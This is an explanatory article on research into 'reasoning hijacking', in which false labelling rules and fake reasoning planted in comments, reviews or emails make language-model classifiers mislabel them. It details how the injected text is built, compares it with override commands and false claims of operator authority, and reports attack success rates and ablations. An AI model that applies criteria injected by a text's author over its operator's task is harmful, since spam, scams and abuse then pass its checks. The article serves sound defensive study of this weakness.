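# Why language-model classifiers follow rules injected into the text they judge

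## What does a language-model classifier do, and what counts as a shortcut?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as toxic or non-toxic, positive or negative, or spam or legitimate. Websites use classifiers to moderate comments, and mail providers use them to filter spam. Engineers have long trained a separate program for each task, on thousands of examples labelled by people. Large language models, which have learned from a lot of text to continue whatever they are given, make this separate training optional. An operator describes the task in ordinary words, adds the text to be classified, and takes the model's answer as the label.

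If the author of a comment or an email adds a false rule about how to label it, many models apply the rule. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) found this with toxic comments, film reviews and spam. The weakness starts with how the input reaches the model.

That input has two parts. The *trusted instruction* comes from the operator and states the classification task. The *untrusted data* is the comment, review or email to be classified, whose author may be hostile. Liu and colleagues write the label as a function *f*(*I*, *x*) of the instruction *I* and the data *x*. Although this notation separates the two, the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

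Operators mark where the data begins and ends. The prompts in *Reasoning Hijacking* give the task first, then the text between rows of dashes, then the question again. *AustroTox* (2024), a dataset of Austrian German comments on news articles, puts the task and a definition of toxicity in a system message and the comment in a user message. The model has to answer 1 or 0 in a machine-readable format. But the dashes and message headings are only more tokens in the same sequence, and nothing in the standard architecture stops a sentence in the data from affecting the answer the way a sentence in the instruction would.

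The model then produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. It may give the label straight away or first write out reasons, which then become part of the input to the label. According to Liu and colleagues, models often list criteria for their decision without being asked. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe such written steps as a kind of external memory in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning. They also report a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks in which writing out steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and elsewhere helped much less or even hurt. So writing an explanation first does not necessarily improve a toxicity label.

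### Where the labels come from

Some labels follow from what a text means, while others depend on a policy that somebody has to choose, and this difference affects how plausible a new rule can look.

Film reviews are the clearest case of the former. The usual dataset is IMDb, a collection of reviews from the film website. Anyone who understands a review can tell whether its writer liked the film without consulting a policy. Mixed reviews are hard, but only because the writer's own verdict is unclear. Researchers can even take the label from the reviewer's star rating. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, did this with reviews of Kindle books, labelling each sentence positive if its review gave four or five stars and negative if it gave one or two. When they checked 500 sentences by hand, the label was right for 484. That figure somewhat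 overstates how easy the task is, since they left out three-star reviews and kept only sentences with words that signal an opinion.

A toxicity classifier needs a policy that defines what counts as toxic. The usual data are comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. In the version that Wang and Culotta used, up to ten people judged whether each comment was rude, disrespectful, offensive or otherwise likely to make someone leave the discussion, and the share who found it toxic became its score. Wang and Culotta counted scores of 0.7 and above as toxic and scores of 0.5 and below as non-toxic, and dropped the comments in between. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities relate to their judgements, later turned the raters' criterion into a graded scale with an option for "I'm not sure". *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) still uses the criterion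 for Reddit posts, and the operator's prompt in *Reasoning Hijacking* repeats it almost word for word.

Other researchers define toxicity differently. *ToxiREX* (2026) asks annotators whether a comment might be "potentially toxic, polarizing, or otherwise negative toward a group or individual". A calm, polarizing remark could count as toxic under this definition but not under the Wikipedia one. Definitions also differ on swearing. The AustroTox prompt has the model mark vulgar words separately because they also occur in non-toxic comments. None of these definitions is wrong, but a forum has to pick one.

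Whether an email is spam also depends on a policy, and on facts that the email may not contain. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of spam sources for mail providers to block, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email and says "it's not about content, it's about consent". Many large internet providers use a different test, which CircleID, a website on internet infrastructure, describes as "mail our users complain about". A classifier that receives only the text of the message has no access to the consent or the complaints.

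It can still do well. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, an early study of trainable filters, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues noted that blind mass-mailing makes a message spam, whatever its content, but that spam also has distinctive language and typical topics. Their filter checked only which of a chosen set of words occurred in a message, and combined the words' frequencies in past spam and past legitimate mail as if each word occurred independently of the rest. With 100 words, and with both kinds of error counted equally, it caught 82.78% of the spam, and 99.49% of the messages it flagged were spam. The legitimate mail came from a mailing list for linguists, which must have made it easier to distinguish from spam.

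The Enron emails, the usual data for spam classification, have a similar quirk. *The Enron Corpus* (Klimt and Yang, 2004) introduced the company's mail as a test bed for software that sorts messages into folders. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* (Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras, 2006) later combined legitimate messages of particular Enron users with fresh spam, and a TU Wien record, *Spam Mails Dataset* (2025), lists the SpamAssassin corpus and the Honeypot project among the sources of that spam. Liu and colleagues cite only the original corpus, but their spam presumably comes from a mixture of this kind. If so, the spam and the legitimate mail come from different sources, and a classifier could score well by recognising Enron's office mail.

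### Shortcuts, learned and supplied

Such a classifier would be using a *shortcut*, a simple cue or rule that gives a label without using the text's meaning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut more narrowly, as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. As an example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use location, whereas a person would have used shape. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed.

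Testing on more pictures of the usual kind cannot expose this, because location and shape give the same answers on those pictures. The test must include cases where the two rules disagree. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and then relied on how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

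Before researchers called such cues shortcuts, they called the problem dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) also lists the name "right for wrong reasons". In text classification the cues are often single words. Wang and Culotta fitted a simple classifier to film reviews and found that "Spielberg" counted in a review's favour, since many of his films get good reviews, while "Seagal", the name of an action-film actor, counted against it more heavily than the word "failure". To tell such cues from genuine ones, they looked for a similar sentence with another word in the same place. If the label tends to stay the same, the word probably did not determine it. Shortcuts do more harm in toxicity detection. *SS-BERT* (2021)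 describes classifiers that treat words for ethnic, religious or sexual groups as signs of toxicity because those words appear more often in toxic training comments. These classifiers therefore flag harmless comments that mention the groups.

Some cues are relevant to the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts "Titanic", which may appear alongside praise in a set of reviews but has no effect on whether a review is favourable, with "not", which often changes the meaning and which human readers also rely on. But "not" never determines the label by itself. A link in an email is a similar cue. Spammers often want a click, so a link is some evidence of spam, but many honest emails have links and some spam has none.

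Large language models still use shortcuts. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment on multi-step questions in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three after the researchers removed questions that a direct association could answer. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of models up to that year, found that larger models were no less prone to shortcuts, and often more so.

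Song and colleagues also separate shortcuts by origin. "Instinctive" shortcuts are preferences that a model brings from training, such as favouring common label words. "Acquired" shortcuts come from worked examples in the prompt. If every example that mentions a city has a negative label, the model may also label the next text that mentions a city as negative. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) showed that models pick up cues from examples in this way without any change to their parameters, the numbers set during training.

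An *injected rule* is a false criterion for the label, placed in the untrusted data without any order to change the task. The model doesn't have to infer a pattern, because the author states the criterion outright. Someone chooses to put the rule in the prompt, and it is gone once the operator deletes it, whereas a cue learned in training is stored in the parameters, affects many texts, and is usually unintended. An injected rule also doesn't need to have worked before. The network with the stars and moons relied on location because location worked in training, but an injected rule may be one that would fail on most spam. Removing spurious cues from the training data would therefore not guarantee that a model ignores an injected rule.

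### One email, one rule, two authors

In an invented example, a stranger's email tells the recipient that they have won a lottery they never entered, that the prize lapses on Friday, and that they can secure it by replying with their bank details and a copy of their passport. The email contains no link. A model that judges the email by its content has plenty of evidence and labels it spam.

Now suppose that the email also contains a rule that only emails with links are spam. (Liu and colleagues use a very similar rule as their example.) A model that adopts this rule looks for a link, finds none, and answers that the email is legitimate. The reasoning is valid, but the rule is false. The lottery and the request for a passport are still evidence of spam, but under the rule they no longer matter. The rule makes a link necessary for spam but not sufficient, so the model would still have to judge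 an email with a link by its content.

The rule about links is an attempt at *reasoning hijacking*, which leaves the task as it is but changes the criteria by which the model decides. In *goal hijacking*, the sender would instead tell the model to answer "legitimate", or to drop the classification and do something else. Liu and colleagues set three conditions for reasoning hijacking. The task instruction stays unchanged, no added text directly commands a label or a different task, and the final label differs from the one the model gives without the addition, so a false rule that the model ignores is only a failed attempt. The second condition can be hard to apply. In their main experiment, the added text includes a mock check of the item against the rule, which ends in the wrong label, and a verdict stated with enough confidence may work much like a command.

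If the same rule is in the operator's instruction, the classifier is right to apply it. With *r* for the rule, the operator's version is *f*(*I* + *r*, *x*) and the sender's is *f*(*I*, *x* + *r*), which differ only in where the rule appears in the sequence. The operator might have a good reason for the rule. For example, a company may already run a separate filter for plain-text scams and want this one to catch only dangerous links. Without a good reason, the rule is a mistake that will let lottery scams through, but the operator has the authority to make that decision. Mail providers already choose whether to judge spam by consent or by complaints, because they run the service and answer to its users.

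The sender has no such standing and has an obvious interest in the result. Spamhaus' *The Spam Definition and Legalization Game* (2003) describes a similar attempt by bulk mailers to persuade legislators to redefine spam as "that which we do not send". If an email contains a sentence about what counts as spam, the classifier should judge that sentence as part of the email and not use it as a criterion. The sentence might be some evidence against the sender, since few honest correspondents write to the filter.

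## What happens when a false rule is added to a comment, a review or an email?

Liu and colleagues measured how often a rule added by the sender changes the label a classifier gives an email. If classifiers judged the rule as just another sentence in the email, the label would rarely change. They released the experiment in January 2026, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it that July in the proceedings of its annual meeting.

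The researchers took random samples of 1,000 Wikipedia comments, 2,000 IMDb reviews and 1,000 Enron emails, each split evenly between two labels. Five models classified them: Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B from Alibaba, Mistral-3.2-24B from Mistral AI, Gemma-3-27B from Google and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI. All five came out in 2025, and anyone can download and run them. They are small and mid-sized models, with the number before the "B" giving their approximate parameter count in billions. Each model labelled every item twice using the same operator's prompt, once with the item unchanged and once with extra text at the end.

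The extra text presented two *refutable criteria*, plausible criteria for the item's true label that the item does not meet, as the policy for that label. Next came *fake reasoning*, a made-up check of the item against the criteria, which concluded that the item failed and the other label applied. A second language model, which Liu and colleagues call the attacker, found the criteria in labelled examples and wrote the text for each item.

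Refutable criteria are easy to find because few spam emails have every typical feature of spam. An unsolicited offer, an urgent tone and a suspicious link all point to spam, but a spam email may have only the first.

In one published case, a reviewer called a film the worst B-movie they had ever seen, complained about the graphics and told readers to avoid it. Under the injected rule, only reviews that criticise the plot and the lack of originality counted as negative. Gemma-3-27B labelled the review positive. The explanation in its output was that the complaints were all technical and so did not meet the criteria.

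The experiment also used false rules to change labels in the opposite direction, from legitimate to spam, from non-toxic to toxic and from positive to negative. Spammers have no use for getting legitimate email marked as spam. The reported rates combine both directions, so they are not exactly the rates at which spam would get through.

One of the three conditions for reasoning hijacking bans direct commands, and the verdict at the end of the fake reasoning comes close to being one. Liu and colleagues recognized this and also tested a version without the verdict, which worked nearly as well on spam.

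### What the attack success rate counts

The measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR). Of the items that a model labels correctly without the added text, the ASR is the share that it labels wrongly with it. Let *y*ᵢ be the true label of item *x*ᵢ, and *s*ᵢ the text that the attacker adds to it. The items that the model gets right on its own form the set

*S* = {*i* : *f*(*I*, *x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ}

and the rate is

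ASR = |{*i* ∈ *S* : *f*(*I*, *x*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ) ≠ *y*ᵢ}| / |*S*|

where the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 emails correctly, and 810 of those 900 labels become wrong after a false rule is added to each email. The attack success rate (ASR) is 810/900, or 90%. The other 100 emails are excluded because the classifier had already mislabeled them.

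They do enter into the accuracy, which is the share of all 1,000 emails with the right label. It starts at 90%. With the rules added, 90 of the original 900 labels are still right, so accuracy falls to 9% if the other 100 stay wrong. That is a loss of 81 percentage points. If 20 of the 100 happened to turn right, accuracy would be 11% and the loss 79 points, but the ASR would still be 90%. In general, with *a* for the accuracy without the added text and *g* for the share of wrong labels that the text turns right,

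loss of accuracy = *a* × ASR − (1 − *a*) × *g*

The two measures differ more when the classifier is weak. If a classifier labels only 600 of the 1,000 emails correctly, and the attack makes it mislabel 540 of those, its ASR is also 90%, but its accuracy falls by 54 points, from 60% to 6%. The ASR shows that the two classifiers are equally easy to mislead on emails they would otherwise label correctly. An operator also needs the accuracy to know how much damage an attack would do.

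The ASR is an imperfect way to compare models because each model has its own set *S*. A model that gets 950 emails right is scored on different emails from one that gets 700 right, and the 700 are probably easier. This may matter here, since Liu and colleagues found higher ASRs where accuracy was higher. The ASR also includes labels that any added text would have changed, and on spam even meaningless filler changed a fair number of Gemma's labels.

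A drift towards one label can't produce a very high ASR in this experiment, because half of the items have each label. If the added text made a model answer "spam" every time, it would get all the legitimate emails wrong but still get the spam right, for an ASR of about 50%. An ASR far above that requires labels to change in both directions.

### Results without defences

Liu and colleagues ran the most extensive tests on Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, with Qwen3-30B as the attacker. They compared the false rules with six goal hijacking attacks. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for the false rules and the three strongest hijacking attacks when the operator takes no special precautions.

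| Added text | Qwen3-4B: comments | Qwen3-4B: reviews | Qwen3-4B: emails | Gemma-3-27B: comments | Gemma-3-27B: reviews | Gemma-3-27B: emails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False rule with fake reasoning | 89.9 | 78.2 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 93.9 | 96.1 |
| Plain command to drop the instruction and give a label | 20.5 | 9.1 | 41.7 | 98.7 | 94.9 | 100.0 |
| Command combined with other tricks | 55.2 | 13.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
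| Made-up conversation that leads up to a command | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.5 |

The false rules changed most of the correct labels in all six tests. On emails, they changed 96.1% of Gemma's correct labels. If those labels were evenly split between spam and legitimate, at least 92% of each kind must have changed, so the rules worked in both directions. For Qwen3-4B on reviews, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 56% in each direction, so the rules may have worked much better in one direction than the other.

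With samples of this size, chance alone could move a rate by a point or two. That could explain the difference between Gemma's results on comments and on reviews, but not the gap of almost 16 points between the two models on reviews. The prompt for comments defines toxicity, but the prompts for reviews and emails do not define a negative review or spam. The rates for comments are not clearly lower, which suggests that the operator's definition did not offer much protection. This evidence is weak because the three tasks differ in many other ways.

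How the rules compare with direct commands differs sharply between the two models. Gemma followed nearly everything. A plain command averaging 18 tokens was more effective than the 200-token rule with its fake reasoning on all three tasks, and the combined attack reached 100% on each. An attacker facing an unprotected Gemma would have no reason to use false criteria.

Qwen3-4B mostly ignored plain commands but followed the false rules. On reviews, the plain command changed 9.1% of the correct labels, while the rule changed 78.2%. The three attacks omitted from the table never exceeded 10% on this model, although they ranged from 35.1% to 99.7% on Gemma. Only the made-up conversation beat the rules on all three of Qwen3-4B's tasks, and it needed about twice as much text.

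False rules are not the most powerful attack on an unprotected classifier, but they can work almost as well as commands to abandon the task, even though they leave the task unchanged. A model's resistance to such commands does not reliably predict its resistance to false rules. Testing Qwen3-4B on reviews with only plain commands would have suggested that it was fairly safe. False rules have a further advantage once the operator adds defences, because most defences target commands.

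### Differences between models and tasks

To test whether the effect depends on particular models, Liu and colleagues used each of the five both as the attacker that writes the text and as the classifier that reads it. They report that every classifier had an ASR above 80% in at least one of the fifteen combinations of three tasks and five attackers. This shows that none of the five is immune in general, but the ASR could still be low in many of the other combinations.

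Liu and colleagues report an "unusually low" ASR for GPT-OSS-20B on toxic comments and for Qwen3-30B on reviews. On spam, Mistral-3.2-24B and GPT-OSS-20B resisted the false rule better than the other models. Gemma-3-27B was the most vulnerable overall. No model resisted on every task, and resistance on one task did not carry over to the others.

Size doesn't explain the pattern. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-30B are among the largest of the five models, but one has the worst overall record and the other did unusually well on reviews. GPT-OSS-20B was more robust on toxicity than elsewhere. A difference in training could explain its toxicity result, perhaps because developers put a lot of work into how their models handle abusive language, but this is speculation because the experiment didn't test any explanation.

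The choice of attacker also mattered. The two Qwen3 models tended to write more effective texts than Mistral-3.2-24B and Gemma-3-27B. ASR therefore partly measures how well the attacker picks criteria that the item fails, and a low ASR may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust classifier.

The headline rates of around 90% are real for the models that produced them, but they are probably nearer the top of the range than the middle. They come from one of the two better attackers, and one of the two classifiers was the most vulnerable of the five. The three models that showed some resistance, Qwen3-30B, Mistral-3.2-24B and GPT-OSS-20B, are missing from the main tables.

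### Criteria from made-up emails

In the main experiment, the attacker model drew its criteria from labelled examples in the same dataset as the items under attack. A real spammer might not have labelled examples of the mail that a particular filter sees, so Liu and colleagues also tested criteria drawn from 1,000 emails that Qwen3-30B invented. The legitimate ones were work, personal, notification and transactional emails, and the spam was phishing, advertisements, scams, malware and fraud. With these criteria, the attack success rate (ASR) was 97.9%, slightly above the rates for spam in the main results.

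That isn't very surprising, because the criteria from the real emails were mostly general ideas about spam, such as urgent language or an impersonal greeting, which a model can come up with from what it already knows. An attacker needs a criterion that sounds right and that the email fails, and neither requirement depends much on the Enron emails. The test also rules out the possibility that the attack depended on quirks of the mixed Enron collection, since criteria from invented emails can't reflect them.

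The attacker still had an advantage in this test, because Qwen3-30B, which invented the emails, was also one of the more effective attackers in the main experiment. The test does not show whether a weaker model, or a person without any model, would do as well.

### Did the model abandon its task?

A wrong label has at least two possible explanations. The added text may have made the model ignore the operator's prompt entirely, which would make this ordinary goal hijacking. Or the model may have continued the task but applied the wrong criteria.

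Liu and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by adding a side task to the operator's prompt, an extra instruction that has no bearing on whether the email is spam. They wrote four versions of the prompt, each with a different side task. The model had to answer with 1 or 0, begin with a greeting and end with a farewell, give any information about the sender, or answer in a fixed machine-readable format. A model that had stopped following the operator's prompt would not be expected to keep doing the side task.

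The test used only emails and only Gemma-3-27B. With the false rules in place, the model still carried out three of the four side tasks about 98% of the time. It scored 76% on the fourth, but only 69% without any attack, so the false rules don't explain why it did worse on that task than on the others. In the main results, false rules changed nearly all of the model's correct labels on emails.

Gemma greeted the user and kept to the format even though it got the label wrong, which is good evidence that it was still following the operator's prompt. An operator may therefore receive a wrong answer in the correct format, and a program that checks only the format would not catch the error.

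The test is less informative about why the label was wrong. A model could obey a direct command to call the email legitimate and still pass the side tasks, because that command needn't interfere with a greeting or a format either. Passing the side tasks shows that the model didn't abandon the whole prompt, but it may still have copied the verdict at the end of the fake reasoning instead of working through the injected criteria. Telling these apart requires testing the parts of the added text separately.

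### How far the result reaches

The main limit is the choice of models. The five have between 4 and 30 billion parameters, and none is a leading commercial system. Yet in the abstract of the published version, Liu and colleagues write that "even state-of-the-art models are highly fragile" and that these models "consistently" prefer injected shortcuts. The experiment doesn't support either claim as worded, because it didn't test the strongest models available and because the rates were low for GPT-OSS-20B on toxicity and Qwen3-30B on reviews. Liu and colleagues are more careful in the limitations section, where they warn that changes in training could alter how susceptible later models are.

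The three tasks also limit the findings because each has only two possible labels, so any change to a correct label produces the answer the attacker wants. With ten categories, a false rule might only make the model drop the correct label, without making it choose the one the attacker wants. Liu and colleagues also caution that the findings may not apply to open-ended writing or to systems that act in many steps.

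All of these results come from one research group, at the National University of Singapore, and no other group seems to have repeated the experiment. The idea has some independent support, though. *The Ranking Blind Spot*, an earlier paper, described attacks on models that rank texts by relevance and reported that they worked on various models. Some of these attacks changed the standard of relevance instead of the task.

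The nearest independent test is *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one of its 90 cases, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item, and the buyer's evidence contains false text meant to inflate the refund. The researchers kept the harmful outcome the same and varied the type of injected text, including a plain request for the larger sum, a false rule about how to calculate refunds, and a false statement about what the records show. Without defences, false rules succeeded more often than plain requests on average across five models.

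This is a fairer comparison of rules with commands than the one in the table above, where the attacks also differ in length and style. But the success rates were far lower, at 17.0% overall without a defence. One likely reason is that every user request named the source that should settle the decision, such as the platform's own order record. The classifiers in the Singapore experiment had no such record to consult. Zhang and colleagues also measured whether an agent took a specific harmful action, which is harder to cause than a switch between two labels.

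Other recent work has tested injected commands and claims rather than rules. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of injected command in seven models. One kind called for a fixed output unrelated to the user's task, and the other called for an answer that looked legitimate but contained an error. On language tasks, the share of items on which at least one of three attempts succeeded was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher for the second kind. This fits the Qwen3-4B results, in which the model resisted orders to drop its task but made mistakes within it.

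Only one of these studies involved ordinary text classification. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) added text to news articles that a classifier had to sort into four topics. The text named a wrong topic and either told the model to choose it or claimed that it was already the article's category. Across five systems, including newer commercial ones, between 15% and 54% of attempts changed the answer to the named topic, not counting articles that the system had already assigned to it. One sentence insisting that the topic was certain, added to a false note from the editors, raised the rate from between 16% and 50% to at least 95% on the three systems that the researchers reached over the internet. But a note that names the label leaves the model nothing to work out, so a false rule might work better or worse on the same systems.

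## How do we know that the rule changed the answer?

Liu and colleagues added text to each item, and any part of that text could have changed the label. Gemma-3-27B might have applied the rule, followed the fake reasoning or copied the verdict. The 200 extra tokens might also have changed the label regardless of their content. To narrow this down, the researchers ran ablations, which are repeat tests that leave out or replace one part of the text.

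The table gives Gemma's attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, when the operator uses no defence. The filler is mock Latin placeholder text. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Added text | Tokens | Comments | Reviews | Emails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text: two unmet criteria, fake reasoning, verdict | 200 | 93.7 | 93.9 | 96.1 |
| The same with one unmet criterion | 166 | 91.9 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
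| The same with two random criteria | 201 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 89.9 |
| Two unmet criteria, no stated conclusion | under 201 | – | – | 92.3 |
| Bare rule: two unmet criteria, no fake reasoning | 55 | 54.8 | 58.2 | 45.5 |
| Filler | 201 | – | – | 30.7 |

Dropping one of the two criteria made almost no difference. The largest loss was 1.8 points, on comments, and chance could explain that.

Removing the verdict lowered the ASR on emails from 96.1% to 92.3%. With about 900 correctly labelled emails, the true loss is probably between 2 and 6 points, so the verdict had some effect, but Gemma was not mainly copying it. Length doesn't explain the loss. When the researchers padded the shortened text back to 201 tokens with filler, the ASR was 93.2%, about the same as without padding.

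The ASR dropped most when the bare rule was used, without any fake reasoning. It fell to 45.5% on emails, less than half the rate for the full text, and by 39 points on comments and 36 on reviews. The rates above 90% were therefore measured for a rule combined with a ready-made check. They are weak evidence about a rule that merely appears in an email, like the one about links in the lottery example, for which the bare rule is the closest test.

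### How much does the bare rule do?

Meaningless filler alone changed 30.7% of Gemma's correct labels on emails. Liu and colleagues treat this as no meaningful increase, but the attack success rate without any added text is zero by definition, apart from variation between runs. The bare rule changed 45.5% of the labels, and some of those changes may also come from adding text rather than from the rule's content.

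The simplest estimate of the rule's own effect is the difference:

45.5 − 30.7 = 14.8 percentage points

An approximate confidence interval needs the number of emails that Gemma labelled correctly without any addition. Assuming 900 of the 1,000, and treating the two rates as independent, the standard error is

√(0.455 × 0.545 / 900 + 0.307 × 0.693 / 900) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, which gives a margin of roughly 10 to 19 points. The rates aren't really independent, because both texts went into the same emails. In the worst case, where no email changed its label under both texts, the interval would widen to about 9 to 20 points. So the bare rule beat the filler by more than chance would produce.

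The size of the effect, 14.8 points, is much less certain. The bare rule has about 55 tokens, while the filler has 201. Doubling the filler to 402 tokens left the rate at 30.1%, which suggests that length hardly matters beyond 200 tokens, but there was no filler as short as the rule. If a shorter filler changes fewer labels, the rule's effect is larger than 14.8 points.

The researchers also tried filler only on emails, so we can't subtract its effect from the bare rule's 54.8% on comments and 58.2% on reviews. Other experiments suggest that this effect might be small. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability, an option or a score. A neutral note changed 1.4% of Jev's correct decisions overall, and 1.8% when it rated film reviews on a five-level scale. But Jev is a different kind of model from Gemma, and a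 neutral note is easier to ignore than 200 tokens of mock Latin.

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, compared their attacks with filler of the same length. Two small models had to choose the better of two answers after the researchers added text to one of them. The added text succeeded if the verdict moved in favour of the answer containing it. Random text succeeded 1.2% to 1.5% of the time, and the shuffled words of a successful attack succeeded 2.8% to 3.1% of the time, against more than 30% for the best attack in its original order. The low rates for filler don't show that it is harmless, because gibberish would usually make an answer look worse, and a change in that direction didn't count.

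### Why filler can change a spam label

Filler may change the labels of emails for a good reason. Spammers sometimes add random text to get past filters, and three of the twenty spam criteria that Qwen3-30B extracted for the attack mention random or nonsensical text. Adding 200 tokens of mock Latin to the end of an ordinary office email makes it look more like spam, so a classifier that changes its answer is arguably working correctly.

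Text added to the end of an email becomes part of the email and may change its correct label, so a change in the model's answer isn't necessarily an error. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), a study of how incidental reading material affects models' decisions, avoided this difficulty by putting each extra passage in a separate message before the task. The facts that determined the correct answer stayed the same, so any change from that answer was an error.

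Like the filler, an injected rule about spam can itself make an email look suspicious. A classifier could reasonably change its answer from legitimate to spam because of the odd text, whatever the rule says, but that would not explain a change from spam to legitimate.

Because the published rates combine the two directions, the ASR is the average of two separate rates if the correctly labelled emails are evenly split:

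ASR = (share of spam relabelled legitimate + share of legitimate email relabelled spam) / 2

The published figures therefore don't show whether the bare rule helps spam get through the filter. The filler's 30.7% could mean that 61% of the legitimate emails were relabeled as spam while every spam email kept its label. The bare rule's 45.5% could likewise mean that it changed the labels of 91% of the legitimate emails and none of the spam, in which case it would get no spam through. But it could also mean that the rule changed 45.5% of each kind. If the filler never changed a spam email's label, the rule's margin over the filler on spam, which is what matters to a spammer, would then be 45.5 points, three times the pooled estimate.

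The stronger versions of the text don't have this problem. Without the stated conclusion, the ASR was 92.3%, so even if every legitimate email changed its label, at least 85% of the spam must have changed too. For the bare rule, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 10% in each direction on comments and 16% on reviews.

Reporting the two directions separately would remove the ambiguity with no drawback. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of injected text in computer security logs, came close to doing this. It counted an attack as successful only when the model called a malicious log harmless, and it used harmless logs to catch any defence that labelled everything malicious.

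### Did the models check the fake reasoning?

For the random criteria, the attacker drew from the list of typical features without checking whether the item had them. The rest of the text stayed the same, so the fake reasoning often included a false claim that the item failed a criterion. In the lottery example, the attacker might tell the classifier that the email makes no urgent request, even though the prize lapses on Friday.

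This barely helped Gemma on emails, where the ASR was 89.9%, only 6 points below the rate for criteria chosen because the email failed them. A model that compared the report with the email should have rejected many of these texts, so Gemma seems to have mostly followed the report without checking it against the email. The truth of the report mattered more on comments and reviews, where Gemma's ASR fell by 23 and 18 points. For Qwen3-4B on reviews, it fell from 78.2% to 42.1%.

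But a random criterion may also happen to be unmet. Most spam has no fake unsubscribe link, for instance, and most legitimate mail has no working one. If *q* is the share of items that really do fail the random criterion, and *m* is the ASR when the report is false, then

ASR with random criteria = *q* × ASR with chosen criteria + (1 − *q*) × *m*

This assumes that a criterion an email fails by chance works as well as one chosen so that the email fails it. If half of the emails fail the random criterion, *m* is 84%, and Gemma accepted nearly every false report. If 90% fail it, *m* is only 34%, hardly more than the rate for filler. Nobody outside the experiment knows *q*, so the figure for emails is weaker evidence than it first appears.

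The reviews allow a better estimate. For Qwen3-4B, *q* can't be above 54%, since *m* would then be negative. The same attacker wrote the texts for both models, so *q* should be similar for Gemma. If *q* is 54%, Gemma's *m* is about 54% too, and a lower *q* makes it higher. On these assumptions, Gemma changed its label for more than half of the reviews with a false report. If *q* is one half, Qwen3-4B's *m* is just 6%, so it checked the reports more than Gemma did, or at least was less easily swayed by them.

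The attacker model had already judged which criteria each item failed, so the researchers could have published the ASR for false reports alone. But the attacker model can also be wrong, so some items may have met the chosen criteria.

Gemma's written answers suggest that it sometimes checked the text against the injected criteria, although not very critically. In one published example, a spam email offers design services, and the injected rule requires spam to have a generic greeting and unsolicited contact details. Gemma wrote that the opening was not personal but not strictly a generic greeting either, and pointed out that the email had no contact details. In another case, Gemma called a comment highly offensive and incredibly rude, yet labelled it non-toxic because it neither attacked anyone's identity nor made accusations. The operator's prompt defines rude comments as toxic, so the injected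 criteria had replaced the operator's definition, at least in the explanation. The researchers picked these examples, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, the explanations are hard to account for if Gemma was only reacting to extra text.

### Is there a command in the text after all?

The verdict comes close to a command, and so do other parts of the full text. The text imitates the model's own reasoning and attributes the rule to the system's settings, which the operator controls.

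The version without a stated conclusion partly addresses this. It drops the verdict and the markers that make the text look like the model's own thoughts, but keeps the false claim of authority and a request to reason step by step. It also still states which label an item gets if it fails the rule and that this email fails, so the model needs only one short step to reach the verdict. Liu and colleagues write that the comparison with filler "definitively proves" that the logic of the criteria drives the result. The comparison does rule out length as the main cause, because the padded version reached 93.2% while the same amount of filler reached 30.7%. But it can't separate the effect of the rule's logic from the effect of the claim about who set the rule.

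This matters because the two explanations describe different mistakes. A model may correctly attribute a criterion to the email's sender and apply it anyway, though senders have no say in how their emails are classified. If the model instead attributes the criterion to the operator, its mistake is about the origin, and applying the criterion would be correct if that attribution were right. An operator would fix the second mistake by making the origin of each sentence clearer, but that might not help with the first.

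There is some evidence that false claims of authority strongly influence classifiers. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, labelled security logs as malicious or harmless. Commands to ignore its instructions never made it call a malicious log harmless, but text that falsely claimed to come from security staff made it do so for 68% of the malicious logs when there was no defence. This result comes from one model and 120 malicious logs, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

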